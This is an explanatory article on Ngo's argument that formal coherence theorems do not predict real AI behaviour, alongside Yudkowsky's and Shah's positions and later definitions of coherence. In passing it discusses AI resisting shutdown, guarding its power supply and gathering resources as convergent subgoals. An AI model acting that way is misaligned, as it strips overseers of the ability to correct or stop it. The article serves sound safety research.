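# Richard Ngo's argument that coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept

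## The claim that powerful AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and Rohin Shah's objection

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems will look like expected-utility maximisers to humans, because a system that visibly departed from the theory would be wasting things it wanted. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, replied in 2018 that every possible behaviour fits this description, so we can't use it to predict anything about what a powerful AI would do. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent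 concept*, a February 2019 post by Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, took this objection further. It argued that the formal theory doesn't limit real behaviour until someone restricts what the agent may care about, and that this restriction doesn't follow from any theorem.

The dispute matters because one argument for AI risk depends on its outcome. A powerful agent with almost any fixed goal would probably find it useful to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental subgoals. If mathematics alone showed that an intelligent machine must have such a goal, the danger would follow from intelligence itself. Otherwise, the case for worry must rest on facts about how people build and train AI.

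### Preferences, lotteries and money pumps

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1947. They start from a set of outcomes, the mutually exclusive things that an agent's preferences rank. An outcome could be "in Berkeley with $500" or it could be the whole future of the universe; the mathematics works either way, and much of the later argument turns on that freedom. A lottery assigns probabilities, summing to 1, to outcomes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

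- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M, and M to N, also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N, at the right odds, is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still prefers L when a third lottery N is mixed into both at the same odds.

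The theorem concludes that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ over outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. If L gives outcome $x_i$ the probability $p_i$ and M gives it $q_i$, the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

Preferences like these are coherent. The agent doesn't need to have numbers in its head, and doubling every utility or adding a million to each wouldn't change any of its choices.

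The theorem also gives no one a reason to satisfy the axioms, since it involves no trades or losses. The usual reason comes from money pumps, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it with a sure loss. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on the online reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi each time. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three rides and ends up back there, having spent $150. Staying put is said to dominate the round trip, because it leaves the traveller in the same place with $150 more.

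Violating independence can also cost money. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires $u(1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(5\text{m})$. The second requires $0.09\,u(5\text{m}) > 0.1\,u(1\text{m})$, which is the same inequality reversed, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both.

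Arbital's example uses a switch and two ten-sided dice to show how this pattern loses money. The switch starts at the $1 million gamble, which pays on rolls of 90 to 99, and the agent pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble, which pays on 91 to 99. If the first die, which gives the tens digit, then shows a 9, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the agent pays a second cent to switch back. If it shows anything else, both gambles pay nothing and the agent has lost the first cent. In either case, the agent would have done better by leaving the switch alone.

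### Yudkowsky's argument

From examples like these Yudkowsky builds a prediction about advanced AI. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent whose preferences or beliefs are incoherent will, in some situations, behave in a way that another available behaviour dominates.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes dominated behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. Any incoherence simple enough for humans to predict in advance is also cheap for the agent, or for whatever process shapes it, to find and remove.
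4. So humans should not expect to predict any particular incoherence in the behaviour of a sufficiently optimised agent, and should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

The second premise requires only that somebody or something registers the particular loss, not that the agent values rationality. Programmers may dislike paying for circular taxi rides, a reinforcement learner may get less reward for taking them, and an agent with a jumble of shifting desires may notice that it has lost $150 and change its own behaviour.

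The third premise is there because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose a lemma B is very helpful in proving a theorem A. An agent asked only about A may give it a low probability, but when asked about A and B together, it may see the proof and give the conjunction a higher probability. A conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts, so the two answers together violate probability theory. Yudkowsky therefore makes only the weaker claim that the agent would have enough computing power to fix any large violation a human could foresee.

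Yudkowsky also lists ways the argument could fail. An optimisation process might overlook an incoherence. Some incoherences might do the agent no harm and so never be worth removing. There might be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that nobody has found. He advises against letting a safety plan depend on the conclusion without further safeguards, so he treats it only as a strong default expectation.

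The premises also assume that the agent already wants something an observer can count. The traveller is worse off only if, as Arbital explicitly assumes, he has a coherent preference for money alongside his muddled preferences about cities. A longer companion piece, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), makes the same kind of assumption. Its character Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and, after three trades, has 5 apples and 1 orange. She has done badly if apples have any positive value to her. Yudkowsky says there that coherence theorems do not settle which things to value.

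### Shah's construction

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah takes it as given that a superintelligent agent would look coherent to us, and asks what we would then know about it. Suppose we have the agent's entire policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation it could meet. Write $h$ for the history of states and actions so far and $a$ for an action, and define

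$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every time step, and any agent that departs from it scores less. The policy therefore maximises $U$, whatever the policy is.

Shah's favourite example is a robot that only twitches. Its motors are wired to a random number generator, so an arm jerks left or right at each step. If the first three jerks are left, right, right, the utility function gives 1 for a left jerk at the first step, 1 for a right jerk at the second and 1 for a right jerk at the third. The robot scores 3, and each of the seven other possible sequences scores 2 or less. If the robot breaks down at the fourth step, we add 1 for breaking down at that moment. We construct the function using only what the robot did.

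This robot is easy to confuse with one that tries to twitch as much as possible over its lifetime. The second robot might well guard its power supply and resist repair, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes the first robot's utility function as giving 1 to whatever its actual twitches bring about and 0 to everything else.

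The construction can fail if some actions end the process early, because an agent could then gain by disobeying the policy once, losing one point but surviving to collect many more. Giving the agent no reward after it first deviates fixes this. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming that the process never ends. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already used a reward of this corrected kind to prove that some reward function makes good behaviour optimal. It defines H as the set of histories in which an AI behaves as its user intends, and gives a reward if and only if the history so far belongs to H. The proof leaves open whether anyone could learn this reward function from a reasonable amount of data.

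*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a formal version of Shah's point for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent picks an action in each state and then moves, possibly at random, to a next state. In any such process, every policy is optimal under some reward function. That function can be chosen to make a deterministic policy the only optimal one, but if the policy randomises, every other policy that only takes actions the original might take is also optimal. For example, a robot that might jerk either way at any moment is optimal under a reward that treats both jerks alike, but so is any other robot that makes only those two moves.

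The same method works for Yudkowsky's traveller. If a utility function assigns a 1 to each taxi ride at the moment he took it, the $150 circuit is the best thing he could have done. The claim that a behaviour maximises some utility function is vacuous, in the sense that it is true of every possible behaviour.

Shah argues that the construction does not leave the VNM theorem without content, because it applies to behaviour in a setting where each action leads to a known result, while most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries. In that setting, we see only that the agent chooses one complete course of the world (a trajectory, or in his phrase a "universe-history") over others, and we can always place the chosen one at the top of a transitive ranking. The theorem can be more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at an instant, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences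 would take that form.

### What Shah means by goal-directedness

Shah thinks the property people worry about is goal-directedness, which he defines only informally. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Two programs might both play perfect noughts and crosses, one by searching ahead for the best move and the other by looking up its moves in a giant table. Their play is identical until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the table program now loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah wants to exclude "goals" such as the table program's goal of following its table, but he admits that he has no theory of where to draw the line.

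By this standard, the twitching robot is not goal-directed. Neither is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, nor one that follows a randomly generated policy. Shah points out that all of them maximise some utility function and that nobody can exploit them, since it is hard to see what they would count as a loss. They could even be intelligent in principle, because a system might contain an excellent model of the world that never influences its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says this is a fact about the people who build AI, which no coherence theorem includes.

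The familiar dangers then require more than coherence. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, the classic source on convergent subgoals, begins by defining an AI as a system with goals. The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic is convincing when the function is wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Functions of that kind already describe an agent with a goal. Among functions that assign 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error might only mean assigning 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe.

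Shah does expect goal-directed behaviour most of the time from an agent that maximises the expectation of a utility function it explicitly represents. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside a machine, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goals. By contrast, in his own construction, a table of $U(h,a)$ for an arbitrary policy with two moves and a hundred time steps needs entries for more than $10^{30}$ histories. But simplicity doesn't guarantee goals, since a function that gives every outcome the same value is very simple and gives the agent nothing to pursue.

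### Shah's later clarifications

Shah later explained the VNM theorem more plainly, as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a full record of what an agent would pick from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes records the same information. Adding lotteries makes the number of options infinite, but the theorem shows that ten numbers, one per outcome, are still enough to describe the choices of an agent that satisfies the axioms. Those numbers can be anything. The danger from AI depends on how a system ranks particular outcomes, such as human survival, and the theorem doesn't determine that ranking.

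He considers a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. If intelligent machines are dangerous in our world, they should be dangerous there too, because the danger doesn't depend on chance. But without chance the axioms about mixtures don't apply, which leaves little beyond transitivity, the requirement that an AI that picks A over B and B over C will pick A over C. It would be very odd if human extinction followed from that requirement.

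Readers often took Shah to be denying more than he does. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructed his target as the argument that an agent that cares about things does best to value them consistently. Shah replied that he does not object to that argument, at least if the things the agent cares about are reasonably simple. He rejects the inference that a superintelligent agent satisfies the VNM axioms, is therefore an expected-utility maximiser, and will therefore seek power and kill us, which includes no premise about the agent caring about anything. Yudkowsky, among others, disputes that this was ever the argument, though Shah says he used to hear it fairly often.

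Shah does not think that AI is safe, either. His post disputes only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals. He thinks a separate claim, that humans are likely to build goal-directed systems, is probably true, because people want machines to get things done and reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward. When he wrote the post, he doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning alone would produce very powerful AI. He later came to think this was more likely, which also raised his estimate that powerful systems will be goal-directed.

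## Ngo's argument, step by step

Ngo agrees with Shah that any behaviour fits some utility function, but he thinks the issue is more complex than Shah makes it look. Shah's construction assigns utility to complete histories, so a defender of Yudkowsky could try to save his claim by defining coherence more narrowly. Ngo tries two natural definitions and argues that any behaviour satisfies both unless we add restrictions based on our own judgement.

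Ngo published the argument in two versions. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* appeared on his blog on 11 February 2019. He then noticed several problems with his framing, rewrote much of the text, and posted the new version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The blog version defines coherence as a property of observed choices, and one of its two definitions includes the Bellman equations, which are used to calculate a state's value based partly on what can follow from it. In a note added later, Ngo says he is no longer confident that these definitions are useful, but still stands by the "broad thrust" of the post. The rewritten version starts with preferences, then turns to what an observer could learn about them. It also adds arguments about indifference and prior beliefs.

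### From hypothetical choices to observed behaviour

The VNM axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over lotteries with known probabilities. Outcomes exclude one another, so once one has happened, the agent's earlier ranking of the others no longer matters. The agent's preferences may also change afterwards. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about the next prize. The preferences are therefore hypothetical. We can ask what the agent would pick from each pair of lotteries, but we can't watch it pick, receive the outcome, and then return to the same position for the next pair.

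Yudkowsky's claim is about what humans will notice while a powerful agent acts over time with imperfect information. The axioms don't apply to such behaviour until someone decides what the outcomes are and how each action reveals a preference between them. Arbital's taxi example relies on an unstated decision about both. It turns three hypothetical preferences into three purchases in a row, which show a cycle only if the traveller's preferences stay fixed and being back in Berkeley counts as the same outcome as being there at the start.

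This first step is purely logical. It leaves open whether someone could write a good definition of coherent behaviour, but the VNM theorem doesn't supply one.

### The taxi loop under two definitions

To bring in time, Ngo treats the world as a Markov decision process without built-in rewards, in which each state is a snapshot of the whole universe. He considers two kinds of preference:

- Preferences over states: the agent wants to spend its time in the states it likes, whatever order it visits them in and whatever happened before. This amounts to maximising total reward, where the reward at each step depends only on the state.
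- Preferences over trajectories: the agent ranks lotteries over complete courses of the world, so what it wants next can depend in any way on what has already happened.

Ngo's traveller starts in San Francisco, pays $50 to go to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose first that the traveller has preferences over states, and that a state is simply a city. Let $V$ be the value of arriving in a city, including the best that can follow, and let $c$ be the loss from paying $50. The traveller could have stayed put each time, so the three rides require

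$$V(\text{San Jose})-c \ge V(\text{San Francisco}),$$
$$V(\text{Berkeley})-c \ge V(\text{San Jose}),$$
$$V(\text{San Francisco})-c \ge V(\text{Berkeley}).$$

Adding these together gives $-3c \ge 0$, which is impossible if the traveller values money at all, so no assignment of values to the three cities makes every ride worth taking.

Now suppose the traveller has preferences over trajectories. By Shah's construction, some utility function then makes the loop the best available choice. On this reading the traveller hasn't wasted the $150, because spending it was part of the trajectory the traveller liked best.

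Yudkowsky uses the loop as an example of incoherence, so Ngo infers that he doesn't have trajectories in mind. Ngo calls this clear in the blog version, but in the revised version he says only that it seems so. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this inference, because Ngo goes on to test both definitions.

### Every sequence of actions is coherent over trajectories

An agent's preferences over trajectories can be incoherent in principle. Someone might prefer life as a doctor to life as a lawyer, life as a lawyer to life as a teacher, and life as a teacher to life as a doctor. We would find the cycle if we could ask about every pair, but an observer sees only the one life that the person lives.

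Ngo therefore supposes that we watch the agent for a limited number of time steps. He counts its behaviour as coherent if we can find a policy and a coherent set of preferences over trajectories such that every observed choice fits those preferences, assuming the agent will keep following the policy. This assumption is necessary because a single action doesn't determine a lottery over complete trajectories, since the odds also depend on what the agent does later.

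Any sequence of actions passes this test, by a variant of Shah's construction. Given a policy that agrees with everything the agent did, we can assign utility 1 to each trajectory in which the agent follows that policy throughout and 0 to all others. No other policy can do better, however chance events turn out. Ngo considers this proof decisive against any claim that agents will appear coherent in their preferences over trajectories, since no agent could appear incoherent.

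### What preferences over states leave out

That leaves preferences over states, under which the taxi loop does at least seem incoherent. Ngo objects that they also exclude aims most people would call reasonable. Suppose you want to write a book that someone reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world contains enough information to settle whether you succeeded. In the year 1000, the record of whether anyone read the book in the year 400 may be missing or forged. A utility function over states has to give two identical final states the same score, even if one followed a thousand years of readers and the other followed a gap. Adding up rewards along the way doesn't help much. If every moment with a reader earns a point, a burst of popularity in the first year could score as well as a thousand years of steady reading.

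Shah suggested another example to Ngo in correspondence. A musician wants to play all of a great song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had already played the rest. The musician's preference depends on whether they actually played the earlier notes, and their present state includes only the false memory of having done so.

Ngo thinks the same is true of much of ordinary morality. People who try to keep promises or act bravely care about how a result comes about, and he argues that preferences over trajectories describe their aims more accurately. He also gives an example from AI design, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal to get the benefits of advanced AI from many services, each with a limit on the time and resources it may use. Such a limit can't be expressed in terms of individual states, because it applies to everything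 the service does from start to finish.

One technical objection is that the laws of quantum mechanics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe may contain enough information to work out its past, including who read which book. Ngo answers that our expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. He adds that if each state did determine its past, a preference over states could depend on the past in arbitrary ways, and all the problems with preferences over trajectories would return. The second answer is stronger because it holds even for someone who takes the physics seriously.

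No coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states. The VNM theorem works for any set of outcomes, and Shah had already said that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in. This part of the step is a matter of logic. Ngo also claims that no argument from outside the theorems is compelling enough to make us expect advanced AI to care about states, which is a judgement about the arguments he knew of.

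One reader argued that the further away an agent's goal is, the more of its actions are only means to that goal, so the more it should look like an agent that values abstract properties of the world and the less it should care about the route. An AI that wants a city on Mars in fifty years has little reason to prefer one sequence of taxi rides to another. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that this is also true if the "states" extend over time. A distant goal may make an agent indifferent to how it gets there, but the goal itself can still span a long period, such as having readers for a thousand years.

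### Indifference between all outcomes

Suppose we accept preferences over states anyway. For observed behaviour, Ngo uses the Bellman equations to state the test. If $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the value of arriving in $s$ is

$$V(s)=R(s)+\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The sum on the right is the value of action $a$. An agent is coherent if there is some reward function $R$ for which every action we saw it take had the highest value available. Ngo assumes that the process never ends and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. He notes that this can make the sum infinite, but sets the problem aside because he doesn't think it affects the main idea.

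The test has no rule for choosing between equally good actions. The natural rule is to allow either. If we do, we can give every state the same reward, so that every action ties for best and all behaviour passes. This includes the taxi loop, because a traveller who is indifferent to everything is also indifferent to money. With $c=0$ and three equal values, the inequalities for the three rides all become $0 \ge 0$.

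Ngo doubts that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to the effects of most of its actions, so he suggests that we could rule out preferences with too much indifference. But somebody has to decide how much is too much, which makes the definition subjective.

A reader suggested a less arbitrary, mathematical way to exclude some reward functions. If we draw reward functions at random from any continuous distribution, the chance of drawing one with more than one optimal trajectory from some state is zero, so we could ignore those functions. The reader conceded that this is still somewhat subjective and doesn't solve the other problems with preferences over states.

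In a small model, the reply lets the test rule out some behaviour. If taxis are free in the three-city example, a traveller who circles forever earns the average of the three rewards, while one who settles in the best city earns the highest. These are equal only if all three rewards are the same, so without ties the endless circle fails the test. But the reply also excludes some ordinary preferences. An agent that cares only about its bank balance is indifferent between states with the same balance, so it usually has many equally good trajectories and is excluded for that reason.

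Ties are also unnecessary if the reward can depend on actions as well as states, because Shah's method then works for every policy. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* starts from this problem and develops a measure of coherence, which Ngo later helped to create. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes a similar point about rewards that we can choose freely at each time step.

### Freely chosen prior beliefs

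So far the agent has known which state it is in and what its actions are likely to do. Real agents don't know this, so Ngo moves to a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent receives only limited information about the current state. We can fairly ask only that such an agent take the action that is best according to its beliefs, even if another action would in fact be better.

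We then need to know what the agent believes. Ngo says we can't deduce this from its behaviour or, in general, from its internal workings. He thinks the closest we can get is to call an agent coherent if some coherent set of preferences and some prior would together make each action look best to the agent as it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. A prior is a set of beliefs held before any evidence comes in.

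This weaker test excludes no behaviour, because we see only a limited number of actions and can always invent a prior strange enough to explain them. The traveller may value money after all, but have set out convinced that anyone who takes four taxis in a row receives $1,000. Four rides cost $200, so the traveller expects to gain $800. After three rides and $150, nothing the traveller has seen contradicts the belief. If we watch for longer, we can choose a prior in which the prize requires more rides.

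If we allow any prior, the conclusion follows logically. The obvious remedy is to allow only reasonable priors, and most people would agree that the traveller's prior isn't reasonable. Ngo objects that "reasonable" is a very vague term and that there is no consensus on what it means. A better theory of priors would weaken this objection.

### States that never come back

The last problem would remain even if we settled how to treat ties and priors. The inequalities for the taxi loop produced a contradiction because $V(\text{San Francisco})$ appeared in both the first and the last. But if a state is a snapshot of the whole universe, the traveller never returns to the state they left. They may be sunburned, they are slightly older, the sun has moved, and they remember the journey. Call the new state San Francisco′. The third inequality becomes

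$$V(\text{San Francisco}')-c \ge V(\text{Berkeley}),$$

and there is no longer a contradiction. If the four states are worth $0, $60, $120 and $180 to the traveller, in the order of the visits, each $50 ride brings a gain of $10. The same trick works for any series of choices, since no two of them are ever between the same set of states.

Ngo keeps memories in the state despite this problem, and a footnote in the blog version explains why. An agent might go from a good state to a bad one and back to learn something, and if memories didn't count, this sensible exploration would look like a taxi loop. Even a few bits of information can be extremely valuable, so two states that differ only in what the agent remembers sometimes deserve very different treatment.

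In everyday life we ignore most small differences. If Ngo offers you an ice-cream and you refuse, and a second later he offers it again and you accept, he will take that as evidence that your preferences are incoherent. Strictly speaking, the offers were different, because accepting the second leaves you with an ice-cream and a memory of having refused one. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks the pattern of static on a television makes an important difference between two outcomes, but no coherence theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about it. The researcher Wei Dai responded by proposing coarser outcomes, which group together trajectories that nothing in our world is likely to distinguish.

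Another reader thought Ngo was asking too much. Even if it is hard to write down a model in which the taxi loop is a mistake, the reader argued, we obviously don't expect a superintelligent AI to be so predictably stupid. Ngo answered that what counts as stupid depends on what the agent wants. An agent whose goal is to follow certain duties might do best by violating the VNM axioms. The reader is surely right about what we expect, but that expectation comes from our sense of which goals an AI is likely to have, and Ngo's point is that it doesn't follow from the theorems.

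### Utility functions that change

The blog version includes one more argument, which Ngo later cut. He wrote that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. A traveller whose tastes changed after every ride could go round the loop and act sensibly each time, given their tastes at that moment. Ngo mentions people who choose to change what they want, as well as blackmail and brain damage.

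He didn't put much weight on this even then, because he expected a very capable AI to protect its utility function. An agent that can't affect the world loses nothing if its utility function changes, but one that can shape the world perfectly can only lose, by its current standards, if it later aims at something else.

A reader objected that the argument fails for a different reason. If you can foresee that your future self will want something else, you could trade with that future self and merge your two utility functions into one, which seems strictly better than working against each other. For example, someone who wants to save money now but expects to want to spend it all next year could agree on a budget that suits both selves. Ngo said he hadn't considered this and would need to think about it. The possibility of such a trade gives an agent a good reason to settle on a single utility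 function when it can foresee a change and hold its future self to the deal. The objection doesn't cover unexpected brain damage, and the merged utility function could still be over trajectories.

### Ngo's conclusion

Ngo then lists the conditions needed to make Yudkowsky's claim both true and informative. The agent would have to be coherent with respect to states, classified by the features humans consider important, excluding any that are essentially spread over time. It would also need a reasonable prior and could not be indifferent between too many options.

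Ngo says that the standard coherence arguments no longer support this qualified claim, because they are mathematical and terms like "important" and "reasonable" have no mathematical definition. He doesn't say the claim is false, but it would need its own evidence about what advanced AI systems will care about and believe.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict how real agents will behave, and use Shah's informal idea of goal-directedness instead. He admits that goal-directedness is subjective too, but thinks its subjectivity is more explicit, and it doesn't rule out any of the goals that humans have.

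## Can coherent behaviour be defined so that some behaviour fails the test?

Ngo's advice to abandon formal coherence would be premature if someone could define it so that some behaviour fails the test. Several researchers have proposed definitions that exclude some behaviour, or at least give it a low score, but each definition depends on an assumption that doesn't come from the VNM theorem.

### Merging outcomes that nobody would tell apart

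In his 2019 reply to Ngo, Wei Dai redefines outcomes so that two trajectories count as the same outcome if no optimisation process that could affect us, or that we could affect, is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process is anything that pushes the world towards some result, such as a company, natural selection or the training of an AI. Dai adds that decision theorists often use coarse outcomes like these, which describe things people might care about and leave out microscopic detail.

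Shah's utility function for the twitching robot gave its highest score to one exact sequence of three jerks. Presumably nobody cares which of the eight possible sequences occurs, so Dai would merge them into one outcome. Every utility function must then give all eight the same score, which rules out Shah's function.

The robot can still pass a test that allows ties. If we assign utility 1 to the merged outcome and 0 to every other outcome, the robot has done as well as possible, and so have the seven robots that twitch differently. Any single course of events can pass this way, because we can always assign 1 to the outcome that includes it. For some behaviour to fail, we would have to either restrict ties, which brings back Ngo's problem about indifference, or find out how the agent chooses between the same outcomes on several occasions.

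Dai's definition also requires us to know which optimisation processes exist and what they care about. The AI is one of these processes, so we can't sort all the outcomes without guessing its goals. Ngo replied with Shah's point that such an argument rests on empirical facts about the people who build AI. He added that if we rely on facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help much. Dai only wanted to show that Yudkowsky's claim has a reasonable reading that Shah's construction doesn't refute, and he said he wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw from that claim.

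Shah thought the larger conclusion was that we can infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it maximises expected utility. If so, we could influence the details of a superintelligent AI only through its utility function, and we could discard any safety method that doesn't change that function. Dai answered that Yudkowsky had explicitly disclaimed this conclusion. On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes cognitively powerful agents from highly optimised ones. He says a powerful agent might not look coherent if people ran fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power and prevented the result from improving itself or creating other agents.

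Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure. Shah would have said at least 95%, but he admitted that he didn't know what "optimised" meant, since known algorithms such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm already seemed highly optimised to him. He still offered to bet at even odds that he had the gist of Yudkowsky's view. Dai seems to be right about the text, because Yudkowsky would have given a premise more than 75% if he thought mathematics guaranteed it. But then Yudkowsky's argument depends partly on how people will produce powerful agents.

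### Fine individuation in philosophy

Philosophers had already spent decades asking when we may count two outcomes as different. They call splitting outcomes into narrower ones "fine individuation". John Broome discusses it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), where he attacks a view named after David Hume. A Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some sets of preferences are irrational together, such as intransitive ones.

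Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. But Maurice may feel that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we count staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on what he turned down, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

1. home, having turned down Rome
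2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

Sometimes this kind of redescription is clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen imagines a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but who politely takes the small apple when the only other choice is the big one. We wouldn't call the guest irrational. But if people can split one outcome into two whenever they like, they can explain away any cycle of preferences, and no behaviour would violate transitivity.

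Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considers a variant in which we may distinguish outcomes however we like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that don't differ in such a way. Both rules mean judging some preferences irrational in themselves, so Broome concludes that nobody can be a moderate Humean. His rule works much like Dai's, except that it requires a theory of what it is rational to care about, whereas Dai's requires a forecast of what anything is likely to care about.

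More than twenty years before Ngo, James Dreier made the same point about states that never recur. Suppose someone picks X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X. Dreier argued in 1996 that these choices can't reveal intransitive preferences, because the Y on offer the second time is not exactly the same as the first. His remedy is to ask the person. If they don't care which alternative they turned down, or never noticed the cycle, their preferences are irrational after all. Someone can fail this test, but it relies on what they think as well as what they do. To apply it to an AI, we would need an honest answer from the system or a way to read its reasons from its internal workings.

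### Choices in situations that never arose

Shah has conceded that saying an agent maximises expected utility is not vacuous if we know its counterfactual behaviour (what it would do in situations that didn't occur). But his construction already starts from a complete policy, which includes the agent's responses to histories that never happened. The extra information that matters is how the agent would choose if it had different options, with the same outcomes on offer each time.

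Shah's example has ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs. If the agent must pick one outcome from each pair, there are $2^{45}$ possible patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion. Only $10!$ of them, about 3.6 million, match some ranking of the ten outcomes. An agent that chose at random would have roughly a one in ten million chance of choosing transitively. The outcomes could even be complete trajectories, so the person with circular preferences about careers would now fail the test.

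We can restart a computer program from a saved copy and offer it a different one of the 45 pairs each time, but we can't return a person to the same moment. The ten outcomes must also stay the same whichever pair we offer. If becoming a doctor after turning down law is a different outcome from becoming a doctor after turning down teaching, no outcome appears in two choices, and every pattern of choices passes the test again.

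A critic called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as maximising expected utility. The critic's example was *E. coli*, a bacterium that has to search for food with limited resources. One could use coherence theorems to predict how it swims, and those predictions could be wrong. Shah conceded to the critic that when we study a particular system, it is often easy to see what counts as a limited resource, and the theorems then have content.

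But Ngo didn't think this changed his main conclusion, though he said he might have to retitle his post "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". From the argument he was attacking, we know only that a future AI is intelligent, which isn't enough to work out its counterfactual choices. Passing the test wouldn't show that the AI is dangerous either, since an AI with any of the 3.6 million rankings would pass.

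### Agents that care only about the final state

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives the test content by restricting when the agent can receive anything it values. His agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time $T$. Earlier states matter only because of where they can lead, so in a world without chance their values must satisfy

$$V_t(s)=\max_{s'\text{ reachable from }s} V_{t+1}(s').$$

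This is the Bellman equation without the reward that Ngo's version adds at every step. In one of Wentworth's examples, a player who holds the number 23 can keep it or change it to 22, 25 or 70, so the value of holding 23 on this turn must equal the highest of those four numbers' values on the next turn. We can check this without knowing which final numbers the player wants, because the equation depends only on the available moves.

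In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and David Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal for any values over final states, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good. The simplest example has two states, A and B, and an agent that can stay where it is or move to the other. Suppose its policy is always to move. At the last decision, it would go from A to B and from B to A, so the policy is optimal only if

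$$V_T(B)\ge V_T(A)\quad\text{and}\quad V_T(A)\ge V_T(B).$$

The two values must be equal, which is the trivial case, so the policy fails. A policy of always staying put fails for the same reason. Wentworth has also considered a stricter rule that requires an agent to choose at random between equally good options. This agent never randomises, so both inequalities would have to be strict, and they would contradict each other.

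A lot of odd behaviour still passes the theorem's test. If we add a third state, C, the agent can circle between A and B for ever and still pass, as long as it values A and B equally and values C less. A policy fails only when its inconsistent choices link all the final states.

The test must also cover counterfactual behaviour. Suppose we watch the agent for two steps and see it go from A to B and back to A. This is sensible if it wants to finish in A, because it loses nothing by going to B first. The inconsistency appears only when we ask what it would have done if it had been in A just before the last step.

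Wentworth and Lorell say that setting all earlier rewards to zero is essential to the proof, since freely chosen rewards could make any behaviour optimal. They defend the restriction by arguing that coherence is mainly about planning for distant results. They compare it to an electric field, which can have any shape if we can put charges anywhere but must follow strict rules in empty space. The result extends to policies that are only nearly optimal, and to occasional rewards with long gaps between them. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, so it doesn't answer Ngo's objection about freely chosen priors.

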